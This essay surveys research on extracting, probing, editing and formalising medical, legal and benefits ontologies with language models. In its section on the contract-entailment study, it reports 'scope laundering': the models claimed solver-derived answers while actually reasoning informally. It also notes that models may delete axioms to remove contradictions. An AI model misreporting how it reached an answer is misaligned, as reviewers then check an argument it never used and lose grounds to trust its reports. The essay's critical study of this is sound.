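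Researchers have since probed inner layers and larger models. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to sort word pairs into five kinds: synonyms, opposites, pairs with a broader term, pairs with a narrower term and unrelated words. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 98% of opposites, 84% of narrower terms and 75% of broader terms. Missing a quarter of the broader terms is a serious problem for an ontology, which is organised mainly by is-a relations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a probe's success depends heavily on the relation, so a good result for is-a would be weak evidence of how well a probe handles relations such as a disease's cause or site.

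#### Readable information may not be in use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, so a hierarchy read out this way may not determine the model's answers. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers kept only relations that the models had answered correctly, so the knowledge was in the models. They learned a direction in the activations for each parent, such as "part of France", and used these directions to predict the parents of other items. They then edited the activations for "Paris is part of" by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became more likely than France as the next word.

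For Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52–93% of cases, depending on the subject, and the edits worked in 35–67%. One edit made the model place the Indian town of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to make it call LeBron James a tennis player instead of a basketball player. The gap between identifying parents and editing answers was widest in the largest model, Qwen3 14B. On the items that all four models answered correctly, its directions identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time, but edits changed its answers only 12% of the time. Llama's directions also placed the dolphin under fish, although the model had answered the question about it correctly, so an auditor relying on the probe would have reported an error that the model doesn't make.

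Qwen3 14B may use the hierarchy in a form that a linear method cannot capture, so a failed edit does not prove that the model ignores it. In other tasks, models do use some of what probes find. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models trace paths through small trees described in the prompt and found a few directions in the activations that track depth and distance in the tree. Erasing these directions made the models fail many tasks they had solved before. On maths word problems, where the steps of a solution also form a tree, erasing the distance directions lowered a 14-billion-weight chat model's score by 33.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. For a reasoning model of the same size, the difference was much smaller (5.5 against 2.7). These experiments concern trees that the model reads or builds while it works, not a disease hierarchy it learned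 in training.

Probes can also target truth directly. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then measured the chance that a probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance dropped by only 0.03 on new medical specialties, by about 0.10 in the other styles, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions.

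The format of the questions did not explain the larger drop, so the probes had probably learned something about the first collection as well as about medicine. They also did no better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether the answer is correct and measuring how strongly it favours "yes". For now, a doctor would learn about as much by asking a model as by probing it. The models in all these experiments are small, partly because outsiders cannot access the activations of the leading commercial ones.

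### Extracting an ontology by asking questions

If a model's knowledge is hard to read, one can try to get the model to dictate it. In active learning, a program asks a "teacher" questions and builds up a formal description of what the teacher knows. Ozaki, in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, surveys the use of this approach on language models. Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, applied it to ontologies in EL, the small description logic on which EL++ builds. Their program receives a list of class and relation names and works as follows:

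1. It asks about every pair of classes, in the form "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?", and records each "yes" as an axiom.
2. It generates a batch of random statements, asks the model whether each is true, and compares the answers with what the axioms entail.
3. If the model accepts a statement that the axioms do not entail, the program asks further questions to reduce it to a short, informative axiom, adds that axiom and returns to step 2.
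4. When a whole batch produces no disagreement, it stops.

Magnini and colleagues tried to reconstruct five small ontologies with four open models from 2023 and 2024. They also ran the program with a perfect teacher, which answered from the original ontology. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

| Ontology | Statements per batch | Average F1 with language models | F1 with perfect teacher |
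|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 542 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Cell types | 1,119 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Football | 341 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Family generations | 847 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| University | 139 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The perfect teacher's scores show that the program works, so most of the loss comes from the models' answers. Llama 3 8B had an average recall of 95% but a precision of only 22%, because it answered "true" far too often. On modules of GALEN, a medical ontology, the best of the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.43, which was better than chance on every module the program completed but far from usable. Current models would surely do better. The best single run on animals already reached 0.78 with a clearer prompt.

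#### How many questions it takes

The batch sizes come from a general formula. To keep disagreement between the ontology and the teacher below a rate ε, except with probability δ, the program needs

ln(|H| / δ) / ε

statements, where |H| is the number of different ontologies it could have arrived at. With only one candidate and δ = 0.05, this is ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε, which is the earlier rule for error-free tests. But the animal ontology has 12 axioms, which the program could choose from 6,936 possible ones, so |H| is 6,936¹². With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 542.

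For 350,000 axioms chosen from 122.5 billion possible is-a relations, the same loose settings would require about 45 million statements. With ε at one in a million, the number would be about 9 trillion, far more than the number of possible pairs. An examiner could avoid this by finishing the ontology first and then drawing a fresh sample, so that the 3/n rule applies again. Either way, the result measures how well the written ontology matches the model's answers. A faithful extraction will include the model's errors, such as any it makes about algae.

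The extracted ontology is also more consistent than the model's answers. If the model answers that two axioms are true but that a statement following from them is false, the program counts the statement as true. If the model answers the same question differently later, the program keeps the first answer. Magnini and colleagues need both rules to get a usable ontology, but readers of the result can't see the contradictions.

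#### Asking for counterexamples

Formal concept analysis, a related method, works on a table of objects and attributes. *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) applies it to rare ataxias, diseases that impair coordination. Each row of the table is a disease and each column is a symptom or other finding. The program looks for rules that hold for the diseases already in the table, such as "every disease with ataxia, cerebellar atrophy and tremor also involves slurred speech". It then prompts a language model for a disease that breaks the rule. If the model returns one, the program adds the disease to the table. Otherwise it accepts the rule.

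Yang and Lee's main system looks up disease descriptions, but they also ran the method with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without retrieval. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.54 on individual table entries and 0.41 on rules. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and 0.67, but on a table of only 15 diseases and 30 findings, which makes high scores easier. The two runs ended early, after 12 and 10 rounds, while the systems with retrieval kept adding new diseases and findings.

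That early end is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show completeness, because the method accepts a rule when the model produces no exception. If the model never learned about the one rare disease that breaks a rule, or fails to recall it at that moment, the method accepts a false axiom, and nothing in the written result marks it as false.

Asking a model costs little. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged all 19,520 combinations of 122 diseases and 160 findings for 38 cents. At the same price per question, asking about all 122.5 billion pairs in the large ontology would cost about $2.4 million, less than a fifth of SNOMED International's income in 2023. But GPT-4o-mini's precision on the ataxia table was 22% and its recall 54%, and the 122.5 billion answers would be of little use until someone had established which were right.

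### Changing one fact and following the consequences

When an editor changes an axiom in an ontology, the reasoner recomputes everything that follows from it. If a model's knowledge were organised the same way, a model that learned a new fact should also learn its consequences. Researchers can test this by teaching a model a new fact and asking it about what follows.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can draw the simplest consequence of a fact, which is the same fact in reverse. Models were trained on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and then asked who directed the film. They almost never named her, although they could complete the sentence in its original order. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those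 parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt rather than in the weights.

A class hierarchy can be queried in two directions, with questions like "What kind of disease is bacterial pneumonia?" and "Which diseases are kinds of pneumonia?" In an ontology, both answers follow from the same axioms. A hospital searching for all its pneumonia patients needs the second, and a model that passes every test of the first might still omit some kinds of pneumonia, so the search would miss patients who have them.

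Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) collected 5,000 such edits, together with questions about their consequences. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model should also say that the two have the same parents. The editing methods of the time often got the edited fact right but its consequences wrong. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

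Elhelo and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. If a model stores several partly separate copies of a fact, correcting one may leave the others unchanged. Thinking before answering often helped the stronger models in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so a model may be able to produce the consequences of a fact even when it doesn't do so immediately.

Checking a model's knowledge matters most when that knowledge has to be updated. Suppose researchers discover that a virus causes a disease previously thought to be bacterial. A company could train its model on the discovery and confirm that the model now names the virus as the cause. It would also have to check that the model has stopped recommending antibiotics, changed its advice on infection control and started listing the disease among viral ones. Each check can catch a failure, but a model that passes them all may still have missed some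 other consequence of the discovery.

### Why every test needs an answer key

The practical difficulty with all these methods is that people must supply or check the correct answers. Somebody has to mark the sampled answers, and a probe needs examples with known parents for both training and testing. The test of an edited fact needs a list of the fact's consequences. Magnini and colleagues could score their extracted ontologies only because people had already written the originals. One can therefore argue that people can show a model contains an ontology only in fields that already have a written one and so don't need the model to replace it.

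DAPLab wrote 3,142 rules before marking tax returns for just 55 invented taxpayers. The accuracy of the answer key also limits what a test can establish. Proving an error rate of one in a million would require a key with a lower error rate than that, and the original MedCalc-Bench key had a far higher one. Magnini and colleagues found that the model Mistral had learned that carnivores eat some animal, which is true but counted as an error because the original ontology does not entail it.

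A program can check a model's answers for consistency without an answer key. If a model answers yes to "Is every A a B?" and "Is every B a C?" but no to "Is every A a C?", at least one of the three answers is wrong. The program can find such contradictions without medical knowledge, but it cannot tell which answer is wrong or find errors that are consistent with each other.

The key also doesn't have to cover the whole field. Doctors could mark 3,000 randomly chosen answers from the model without first writing an ontology. If all 3,000 were right, the error rate would probably be below 0.1%, which would be enough for many uses. But a partial key can't be used to find the remaining errors or show that nothing is missing, because that requires someone to know what the full list should contain.

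### Doctors and lawyers pass exams too

Authorities license doctors and lawyers without inspecting everything they know, relying largely on exams that cover a whole field with a few hundred questions. By the 3/n rule, even a candidate who answered 300 questions correctly could be wrong about 1% of the rest, and the pass mark is far below a perfect score. Leading models already do very well on questions from the US medical licensing exam. If exams are good enough for people, it seems unfair to demand more from a model.

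An exam is only one of the things people rely on when they trust a doctor. Doctors also spend years working under supervision, and examiners have long experience of what they can infer from a human candidate's pass. Someone who can treat a rare form of pneumonia will almost certainly know that pneumonia is a lung disease, however the question is worded. The experiments on question formats and reversed facts suggest that the same inference is riskier for a model. A misconception in a popular model can also affect patients in thousands of hospitals at once, rather than just one doctor's patients.

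A model can answer 3 million exam questions, far more than any human candidate could, and its developers can repeat the exam for every new version. A well-designed licence for models could therefore be much stricter than the one for doctors.

The comparison works best when the model gives fallible advice on individual cases, as a doctor does. An ontology is a shared reference. Thousands of people and programs depend on the same written entry, and people have to be able to cite it when they disagree. Hospitals don't ask a licensed doctor to recite the list of diseases whenever they need to find a patient, and a court does not accept a lawyer's recollection in place of the statute. An exam can show that a model is a competent practitioner, but that doesn't make it a suitable reference for other practitioners.

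### Whether certification requires a theory

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a more fundamental objection to relying on exams. Engineers trust a device because they have a theory that predicts what it will do with any input, and tests that support the theory, not merely because it has passed some tests. Nobody has to try a locomotive on beaches and in fields, because the theory of locomotives predicts that they stay on rails.

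Worden illustrates the point with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests. An ordinary calculator that passed 120 tests would deserve trust, because there is a short proof that its method works for any two numbers. The only theory of the lookup program is the table itself, so any untested entry could be wrong. Worden argues that a neural network is in the same position, since a full theory of it would be a list of billions of weights. To certify an AI system, people would need what Worden calls a tractable theory, one simple enough for them to prove general statements about the system. The system's world model, its representation of the things and people it deals with, would then have to be conventional software. A medical ontology with a reasoner could supply one part of such a model.

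Worden goes too far in claiming that a network that passes a test "has only passed that test case, and nothing more". The 3/n rule requires no theory of the device. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries in the multiplication table are right, then probably at least 99.9% of the entries are right, wherever the table came from. The rule cannot support claims about every entry, or about questions unlike those in the sample, and safety engineers often need such claims. Worden also concedes that if a network diagnoses patients better than doctors do in the same circumstances, it may be possible to show that using it is beneficial.

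A neural network has somewhat more structure than an unstructured table. Zucchet and colleagues described in outline how small models look up a fact, and some of the directions that probes find affect a model's answers. This work does not support Worden's view that a tractable theory of a network is literally impossible, but it is far from a proof that a model will never misclassify a disease.

Logicians can prove that a reasoner for EL++ derives exactly what the axioms entail for any ontology written in that logic, but no theory proves that the axioms are true. Like the entries in Worden's table, SNOMED CT's relationships do not follow from a formula the way products do. The ontology has the advantage that a doctor can open the entry for bacterial pneumonia, see that someone has typed "Virus", and correct it for everyone who uses the next edition.

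## Models that write the ontology or the rules

Experts are slow at writing ontology entries. One compromise is to have a language model draft the axioms or rules and let a reasoner, solver or rules engine run them. Experts can then correct the draft. Drafting them requires formalisation, the translation of ordinary text into axioms or executable rules.

### From a contract clause to a formula

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this compromise on confidentiality agreements, in which a company or person promises to protect information that another party discloses. A system receives an excerpt from an agreement and a statement about it, and has to decide whether the statement follows from the excerpt, contradicts it or does neither. It works in these steps:

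1. Find the clauses. The model picks out the parts of the excerpt that bear on the statement.
2. Fix the predicates, which are the properties and relations that the formulas will use. If the excerpt has "Recipient" and the statement has "Receiving Party", the model must give both the same name, or the solver will treat them as unrelated.
3. Translate. The model turns the excerpt and the statement into formulas and adds any assumptions that readers of contracts take for granted.
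4. Run the solver. The model writes a program that tests the formulas with Z3, a widely used solver.

In real use, a lawyer would then review the formulas. In the experiment, an answer key took the lawyer's place.

The excerpt (P) entails the statement (H) if P and "not H" cannot both be true. P contradicts H if the two cannot both be true. In all other cases the answer is "neutral".

One excerpt allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Let

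- U(p) = the recipient may use the information for purpose p
- D(p) = the other party disclosed the information for purpose p
- S(p) = the agreement states purpose p

Then, with ∀p for "for every purpose p" and → for "if … then",

P: ∀p (U(p) → D(p))

H: ∀p (U(p) → S(p))

The solver looks for a situation in which P is true and H is false, and there is one. Suppose a company hands over its sales figures so that the two parties can plan a joint product, but the agreement never mentions the product. Using the figures to plan the product is compatible with P but not with H, so H does not follow from P. P doesn't contradict H either, because the agreement might have mentioned the product, so the answer is neutral.

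The missing assumption is that the agreement states every purpose for which the parties disclose information:

A: ∀p (D(p) → S(p))

With A added, every permitted purpose is a disclosed purpose and every disclosed purpose is a stated one, so H follows. Many lawyers would accept H without noticing they had assumed A, because such agreements usually state their purpose.

### Why strict logic rejects inferences that lawyers accept

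The examples come from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real agreements. Its labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples using the strict definitions. They changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, and made only 20 other changes.

The original labels may still be correct. People who draft contracts write for readers who know how businesses and courts work, so they leave many assumptions unstated. Each example is only an excerpt, so some of the missing assumptions may be in another clause of the contract.

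How strictly to read an excerpt is a matter of judgement. One excerpt covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues gave the label "neutral" to the statement that confidential information may include what someone conveys verbally, because the excerpt doesn't specify that speaking is a way of disclosing. Few lawyers would hesitate to say that it is. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the excerpt or was neutral. A logician settled these cases.

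Wang and colleagues then added reworded statements that no longer needed the missing assumption, bringing the test to 610 examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models. In the second column, the model wrote formulas and then answered by itself. In the third, Z3 gave the answer. The last column shows how many of the Z3 programs were still unusable after three repair attempts.

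| Model | Direct answer | Own formulas, own answer | Own formulas, solver's answer | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

With DeepSeek's and Llama's formulas, the solver scored below the 48% it would have got by always giving the most common label. Unusable programs seem to count as errors. Excluding them, DeepSeek's score would be about 59%, still below that of its direct answers. Many of the Prolog programs that models wrote in Jurayj and colleagues' tax tests also did not run.

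Claude gained most from writing formulas, but its solver score of 74.5% is doubtful. With no unusable programs, that score implies errors on 25.5% of the examples, while the paper's breakdown of Claude's solver errors adds up to about 12%. If the breakdown is right, the solver did better than Claude's own answers.

Using the solver also changed the kind of mistakes DeepSeek made. It wrongly found an entailment in 12.1% of the examples when it answered directly and in only 1.1% with the solver, but the share of entailments wrongly labelled neutral rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. A lawyer checking whether a contract guarantees something may prefer the solver's mistakes, because the lawyer would look at the contract again after a "neutral" label but might not notice a false entailment.

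### Formal answers without the formal reasoning

The second column of the table comes from a prompt that required the model to classify each example by running the solver on its formulas. Models often reported an entailment or a contradiction when Z3, given the same formulas, returned neutral. They had reasoned informally and presented the answer as the solver's, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

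The paper doesn't mention any tool for running code in this setting, so the models may have been unable to follow the instruction. In that case, an honest reply would have been that they had not run the solver.

Ignoring the formulas can improve accuracy. If a model mistranslates a clause, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong formula, while the model can still answer from the original wording. But a lawyer who then reviews the formulas is checking an argument that the model did not use. Developers can avoid this by taking the answer directly from the solver, though errors in the translation can then make the answer wrong. The opposite failure, in which the solver found a correct entailment or contradiction that the model missed, was much rarer, at 0.7–4.4%.

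Some translations contained axioms with no basis in the contract. One clause required only that the parties return materials on request, but the model added permissions and obligations that outlast the agreement. The prompt had asked for unstated assumptions. The solver rejects reasonable inferences if the model adds too few of these, and proves things the contract doesn't support if it adds too many.

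Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver compute the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral answer, and asking a lawyer to accept or reject them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states every purpose of disclosure. This seems the most promising idea in the paper because it would spare lawyers a lot of reading, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it. It also wouldn't reveal a false axiom the model had already added.

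A solver can also help a model repair its own draft. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law in which one model extracts facts and statutes for the prosecution and another for the defence. If the resulting formulas contradict each other, the solver finds a minimal set that conflicts, and the models revise or drop those formulas. After three rounds, human jurists can step in. People don't have to search for contradictions themselves, but a model could remove a contradiction by dropping a true fact.

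In the worked case, a repeat offender sold two grams of methamphetamine and six other tablets. The formal rule allowed up to three years in prison. The system proposed two years, while the court had imposed one year and two months. Both sentences satisfy the rule, so the solver had no basis for choosing between them.

### Drafting the rules for public benefits

Benefit agencies run their rules as software, which they have to rewrite whenever policy changes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports four experiments by Georgetown University researchers on whether models could help. The experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, in seven states. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

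The researchers first asked chatbots about eligibility. Answers to general questions such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?" scored 4.2 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.0 for completeness.

They then gave GPT-4o the official policy documents and asked for summaries and explanations. Its answers on SNAP averaged 4.2–4.8 for accuracy, depending on the state, but only 1.7–3.2 for completeness. One answer said that SNAP applicants in Georgia must be 53 to 59 years old, apparently because the model had used a passage about a work programme. The two scorers were not experts in state policy, so small differences in the scores mean little. The low completeness scores matter more for formalisation, because a programmer working from a summary cannot see which exemptions it leaves out.

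In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right. It did much better on rules that are the same in every state, such as work requirements. When it could look up passages in the policy manuals, it got everything right apart from one category in each state. For Georgia, the document with the answer was missing from the collection, and the model filled in a wrong value from the text it had.

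This is a good result, but people had already done much of the formalisation by writing the template. They had decided which rules exist and what information each needs, so the model only had to find the values. Without a template, the model's output varied too much with the wording of the prompt to be dependable.

The last experiment came closer to full formalisation. GPT-4o received a verified excerpt from Georgia's SNAP manual and had to write a program that determines whether an applicant must register for work. The researchers compared three approaches:

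- With a short prompt, the program was unstable and its results were incorrect. It used an applicant's school status without ever asking for it.
- With detailed instructions, the program ran better, but its results were only partly correct.
- When the model first wrote a summary, then an outline of the logic and then the program, the program did not run.

Working in stages failed because each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. The summary listed registration as a requirement for people aged 51 to 59 but left out the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or who care for a young child. The outline exempted all carers, although the manual exempts only some. An expert could have caught both mistakes by comparing each stage with the manual, but the experiment had no such review.

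### An inconsistency that the first draft hid

A model's draft can also settle an open legal question without anyone noticing. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts profit from selling one's home, up to $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple who file jointly and meet certain conditions, including two years of residence. If the couple don't meet the conditions, their individual limits are added together. People who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, get a proportion of the limit "under paragraph (1) or (2) of subsection (b), whichever is applicable".

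Suppose a husband has lived in his house for years and his wife moved in 12 months before her new job forces a sale. She has completed half of the required 24 months. The statute can be read in two ways:

- Separate limits: $250,000 + 12/24 × $250,000 = $375,000
- Joint limit: 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tested GPT-4o on this inconsistency, which the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified and modelled formally. GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted "whichever is applicable". Adding Prolog rules to the prompts did not increase the number of successful prompts. They ran each prompt once, so the result is a rough indication at best.

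They also had GPT-4o translate the section into Prolog and correct the program until it ran. It still contained four legal errors:

- It included only the separate-limits reading.
- It based the reduction only on how long someone had lived in the home, while the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exemption even for people who had met the two-year requirement.
- It let one spouse's ownership and residence count for both.

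The missing reading is the most worrying error, because a program that contains only one reading cannot detect a conflict between two. It would have returned $375,000 every time, with nothing in the output to show that the statute was unclear. Yadamsuren and colleagues found the errors by having GPT-5 compare the program with Lawsky's formal model, but most statutes have no such model.

The corrected program reproduced both amounts. When the researchers varied the time since one spouse had last used the exemption, the two readings differed for every period under 24 months and agreed from 24 months on. Yadamsuren and colleagues conclude that their method detects inconsistencies reliably, but they checked the program against results from the same model they had used to correct it. They tested only one section and one known inconsistency.

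The statute doesn't specify how to combine the spouses' periods, and whether the two readings conflict depends on that choice. If the program averages the periods and counts at most 24 months for each spouse, the joint limit is 18/24 × $500,000 = $375,000, and the two readings agree. IRS regulations have since adopted the separate limits, but a reviewer who compared the program only with the statute would not learn this.

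### Drafting whole ontologies

*Know Your Limits* and the section 121 study each started from a text that already contained the rules. Scientific fields usually have no such text, so a model drafting an ontology of one must also decide which classes and relations to include. In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2026) had four models each draft ontologies of wine, sewer networks, chemical information and environmental microbiology, 16 in all. Each model received a 120–150 word description of the field, some keywords and a few examples, including fragments of existing ontologies. It listed questions the ontology should answer, extracted classes and relations from them, and wrote these as axioms.

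Programs then checked the syntax, searched for contradictions and scanned for common design faults. They sent each problem back to the model for up to 25 rounds of repair. Of the 16 drafts, 14 had syntax errors, 7 were inconsistent and 14 had critical design faults. After the repairs, none had any of these problems.

These results show that models can repair most of the problems a program can detect, but not that the axioms are true. In GPT-4o's wine ontology, 72 relations were symmetric, like "is married to", and 72 were reflexive, meaning that everything has the relation to itself, like "is the same age as". The experts' wine ontology has one symmetric relation and no reflexive ones. GPT-4o had probably assigned these properties in bulk, yet the reasoners found no contradiction even before the repairs. Fathallah and colleagues also warn that a model may fix a problem by deleting the axiom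 that caused it, which makes the ontology consistent but less complete.

On sewer networks, the drafts were about as large as the experts' ontology, with 110 to 141 classes against 115. Environmental microbiology was very different:

| | Experts' ontology | Highest figure in any draft |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 8,892 | 342 |
| Logical axioms | 16,303 | 494 |
| Levels in the hierarchy | 27 | 3 |

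Nobody could write a complete ontology of microbiology from a 150-word description, and Fathallah and colleagues did not expect the models to. They see the shallow hierarchies as a general limitation of the models, because all four stopped at three levels of subclasses or fewer. But the prompts may have contributed, since the paper's example of an instruction on size asks for "three levels of subclassing". A model that read the scientific literature and worked on one branch at a time could probably get much further, though it would also produce far more axioms for people to check.

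### What people still have to check

Software can take over the search for syntax errors and contradictions. Experts still have to decide which unstated assumptions are acceptable, whether the draft contains an unmarked choice between two readings, whether each axiom is true, and what is missing. They also need test cases with known answers. The Georgetown researchers had none from policy experts, so they had to judge the programs by reading them.

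A model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to what needs checking. *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that suggest corrections to is-a relations in an ontology of metal casting with 270 classes. A search model picked out the 30 most suspicious relations and possible replacements, a language model then judged them, and two experts reviewed the suggestions. With a search model trained on this ontology and Qwen3-8B as the language model, the experts accepted all six corrections that Qwen3-8B had marked as high-confidence, including one that moved chromite sand, a material, out of a class of moulding processes. With a general search model and GPT-4o mini, they accepted only 5 of 16 high-confidence corrections and rejected 10.

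The six accepted corrections are encouraging, but there are very few of them. The experts also reviewed only the relations the system had flagged, so their review does not show how many errors the system missed. Even the experts disagreed about where to put semi-solid metal processing, partly because the surrounding hierarchy was inconsistent.

None of these studies measured the time or money that review takes. Digital Government Hub notes that the effort saved is unclear and that work may shift from programmers to policy analysts. Fathallah and colleagues leave measuring the time saved to a future user study. The nearest figures are for work done by hand. Fariba Sadri's draft of the British nationality rules took two months, and Rector's audit of SNOMED CT took less than three person-months.

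For a statute, then, a model that drafts the rules in minutes might save a couple of months. Even that is optimistic, because part of Sadri's work was discovering what the Act left open, such as the date on which an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. Someone still has to decide such points, and they are easier to overlook when reading a finished draft than when writing the rule, so in law, drafting with a model mostly moves the bottleneck to checking.

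Having a model write the first draft could save more work for a large medical ontology, because such an ontology has many entries, most of them simple. If an expert needed five minutes per axiom, checking 350,000 axioms once would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. An international organisation could manage that, and writing the same axioms from scratch would almost certainly take longer. But this estimate covers only the axioms in the draft. Experts would also have to compare the draft with what they know of the field to find missing axioms, and examine what the reasoner derives to catch errors like the misplaced diabetes in SNOMED CT.

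## Ontologies used to check a model's answers

A program can check a language model's answers against an ontology that experts have reviewed, as Lenat and Marcus proposed. The check can miss errors. It can also flag a correct answer, and a model that has to reconsider a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. A curated ontology, meaning one that experts write and maintain, is useful as a check only if it catches enough errors to outweigh these false alarms.

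### Three questions about Dublin

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tests checks of this kind on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Dublin is a city". A model turns the user's question into a query, a program runs the query on the database, and the model reports the result. The check compares both the query and the retrieved facts with the ontology.

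Their illustration uses a tiny invented ontology. In it, anything with a birth date is a person, no person is a city, and a birthplace links a person to a place. The database also records populations, but nobody has added that relation to the ontology. Three questions lead to three different outcomes:

- When was Dublin founded? The model queries Dublin's birth date. Dublin is a city and a city cannot have a birth date, so the check catches the error.
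- What is the population of Dublin? The model writes the right query, but the ontology has no population relation, so the check raises a false alarm.
- Who founded Dublin? The model queries the people whose birthplace is Dublin. People have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, so the check misses the error, and the user gets a list of people who were born there.

Running the query would have revealed the first error anyway, because Dublin has no birth date in the database and the query returns nothing. A check is useful only for errors that don't show up this way.

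### Axioms as constraints

A reasoner and a check use the axiom "anything with a birth date is a person" differently. Suppose the database gives a birth date for Mary but doesn't record what kind of thing Mary is. A reasoner uses the axiom to infer that Mary is a person. The check requires the database to record already that Mary is a person, so it flags a correct query for her birth date. The check makes the same closed-world assumption as the British nationality program, but applies it to axioms written for drawing inferences. Orzechowski and colleagues credit Motik, Horrocks and Sattler with showing in 2009 that such axioms don't work as checks under their ordinary meaning.

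Because the ontology includes the axiom that no person is a city, a birth date for Dublin is a contradiction under both the open-world and closed-world readings. Without that axiom, a reasoner would infer that Dublin is a person as well as a city, and the birth date would be an error only under the closed-world reading.

Developers can also write constraints separately, in a language called SHACL. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a reasoner first adds the facts that the axioms entail and another program then checks the constraints. If every person must have a name and every student is a person, the reasoning step ensures that the check covers students too. That step would also prevent the false alarm about Mary, but it would make the birth-date axiom useless as a check on the database, because everything with a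 birth date would then count as a person. Somebody has to decide which axioms to use to fill gaps and which to use to report them. Orzechowski and colleagues mostly used the axioms to report gaps, and ran their checks on the facts as recorded.

### An early result without false alarms

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) describes a promising early test in which GPT-4 wrote queries for an insurance database. In the ontology, an agent sells a policy, but GPT-4 sometimes wrote queries in which a policy sold an agent. A set of rules detected such mismatches, and GPT-4 had up to three attempts to repair each query. The share of correct answers rose from 42.9% to 72.6%, and in another 8% of cases the system reported that it had no answer.

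Allemang and Sequeda work for data.world, which sells a product that includes this check. They did not report how often the rules flagged a correct query. The 42.9% figure includes only correct queries that passed the check the first time, so it leaves out any correct queries that the rules flagged. The same prompt without a check scored 54.2% in their earlier study, and measured from that score, the gain is about 18 points instead of 30.

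### Seven models and a protein database

The main test by Orzechowski and colleagues used Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that experts review by hand. Swiss-Prot had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Seven models, from the small Gemma-4-31B to Claude Sonnet 5.5, each answered 210 questions three times, giving 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 came with a query that the program could check, and 15.5% of those were wrong.

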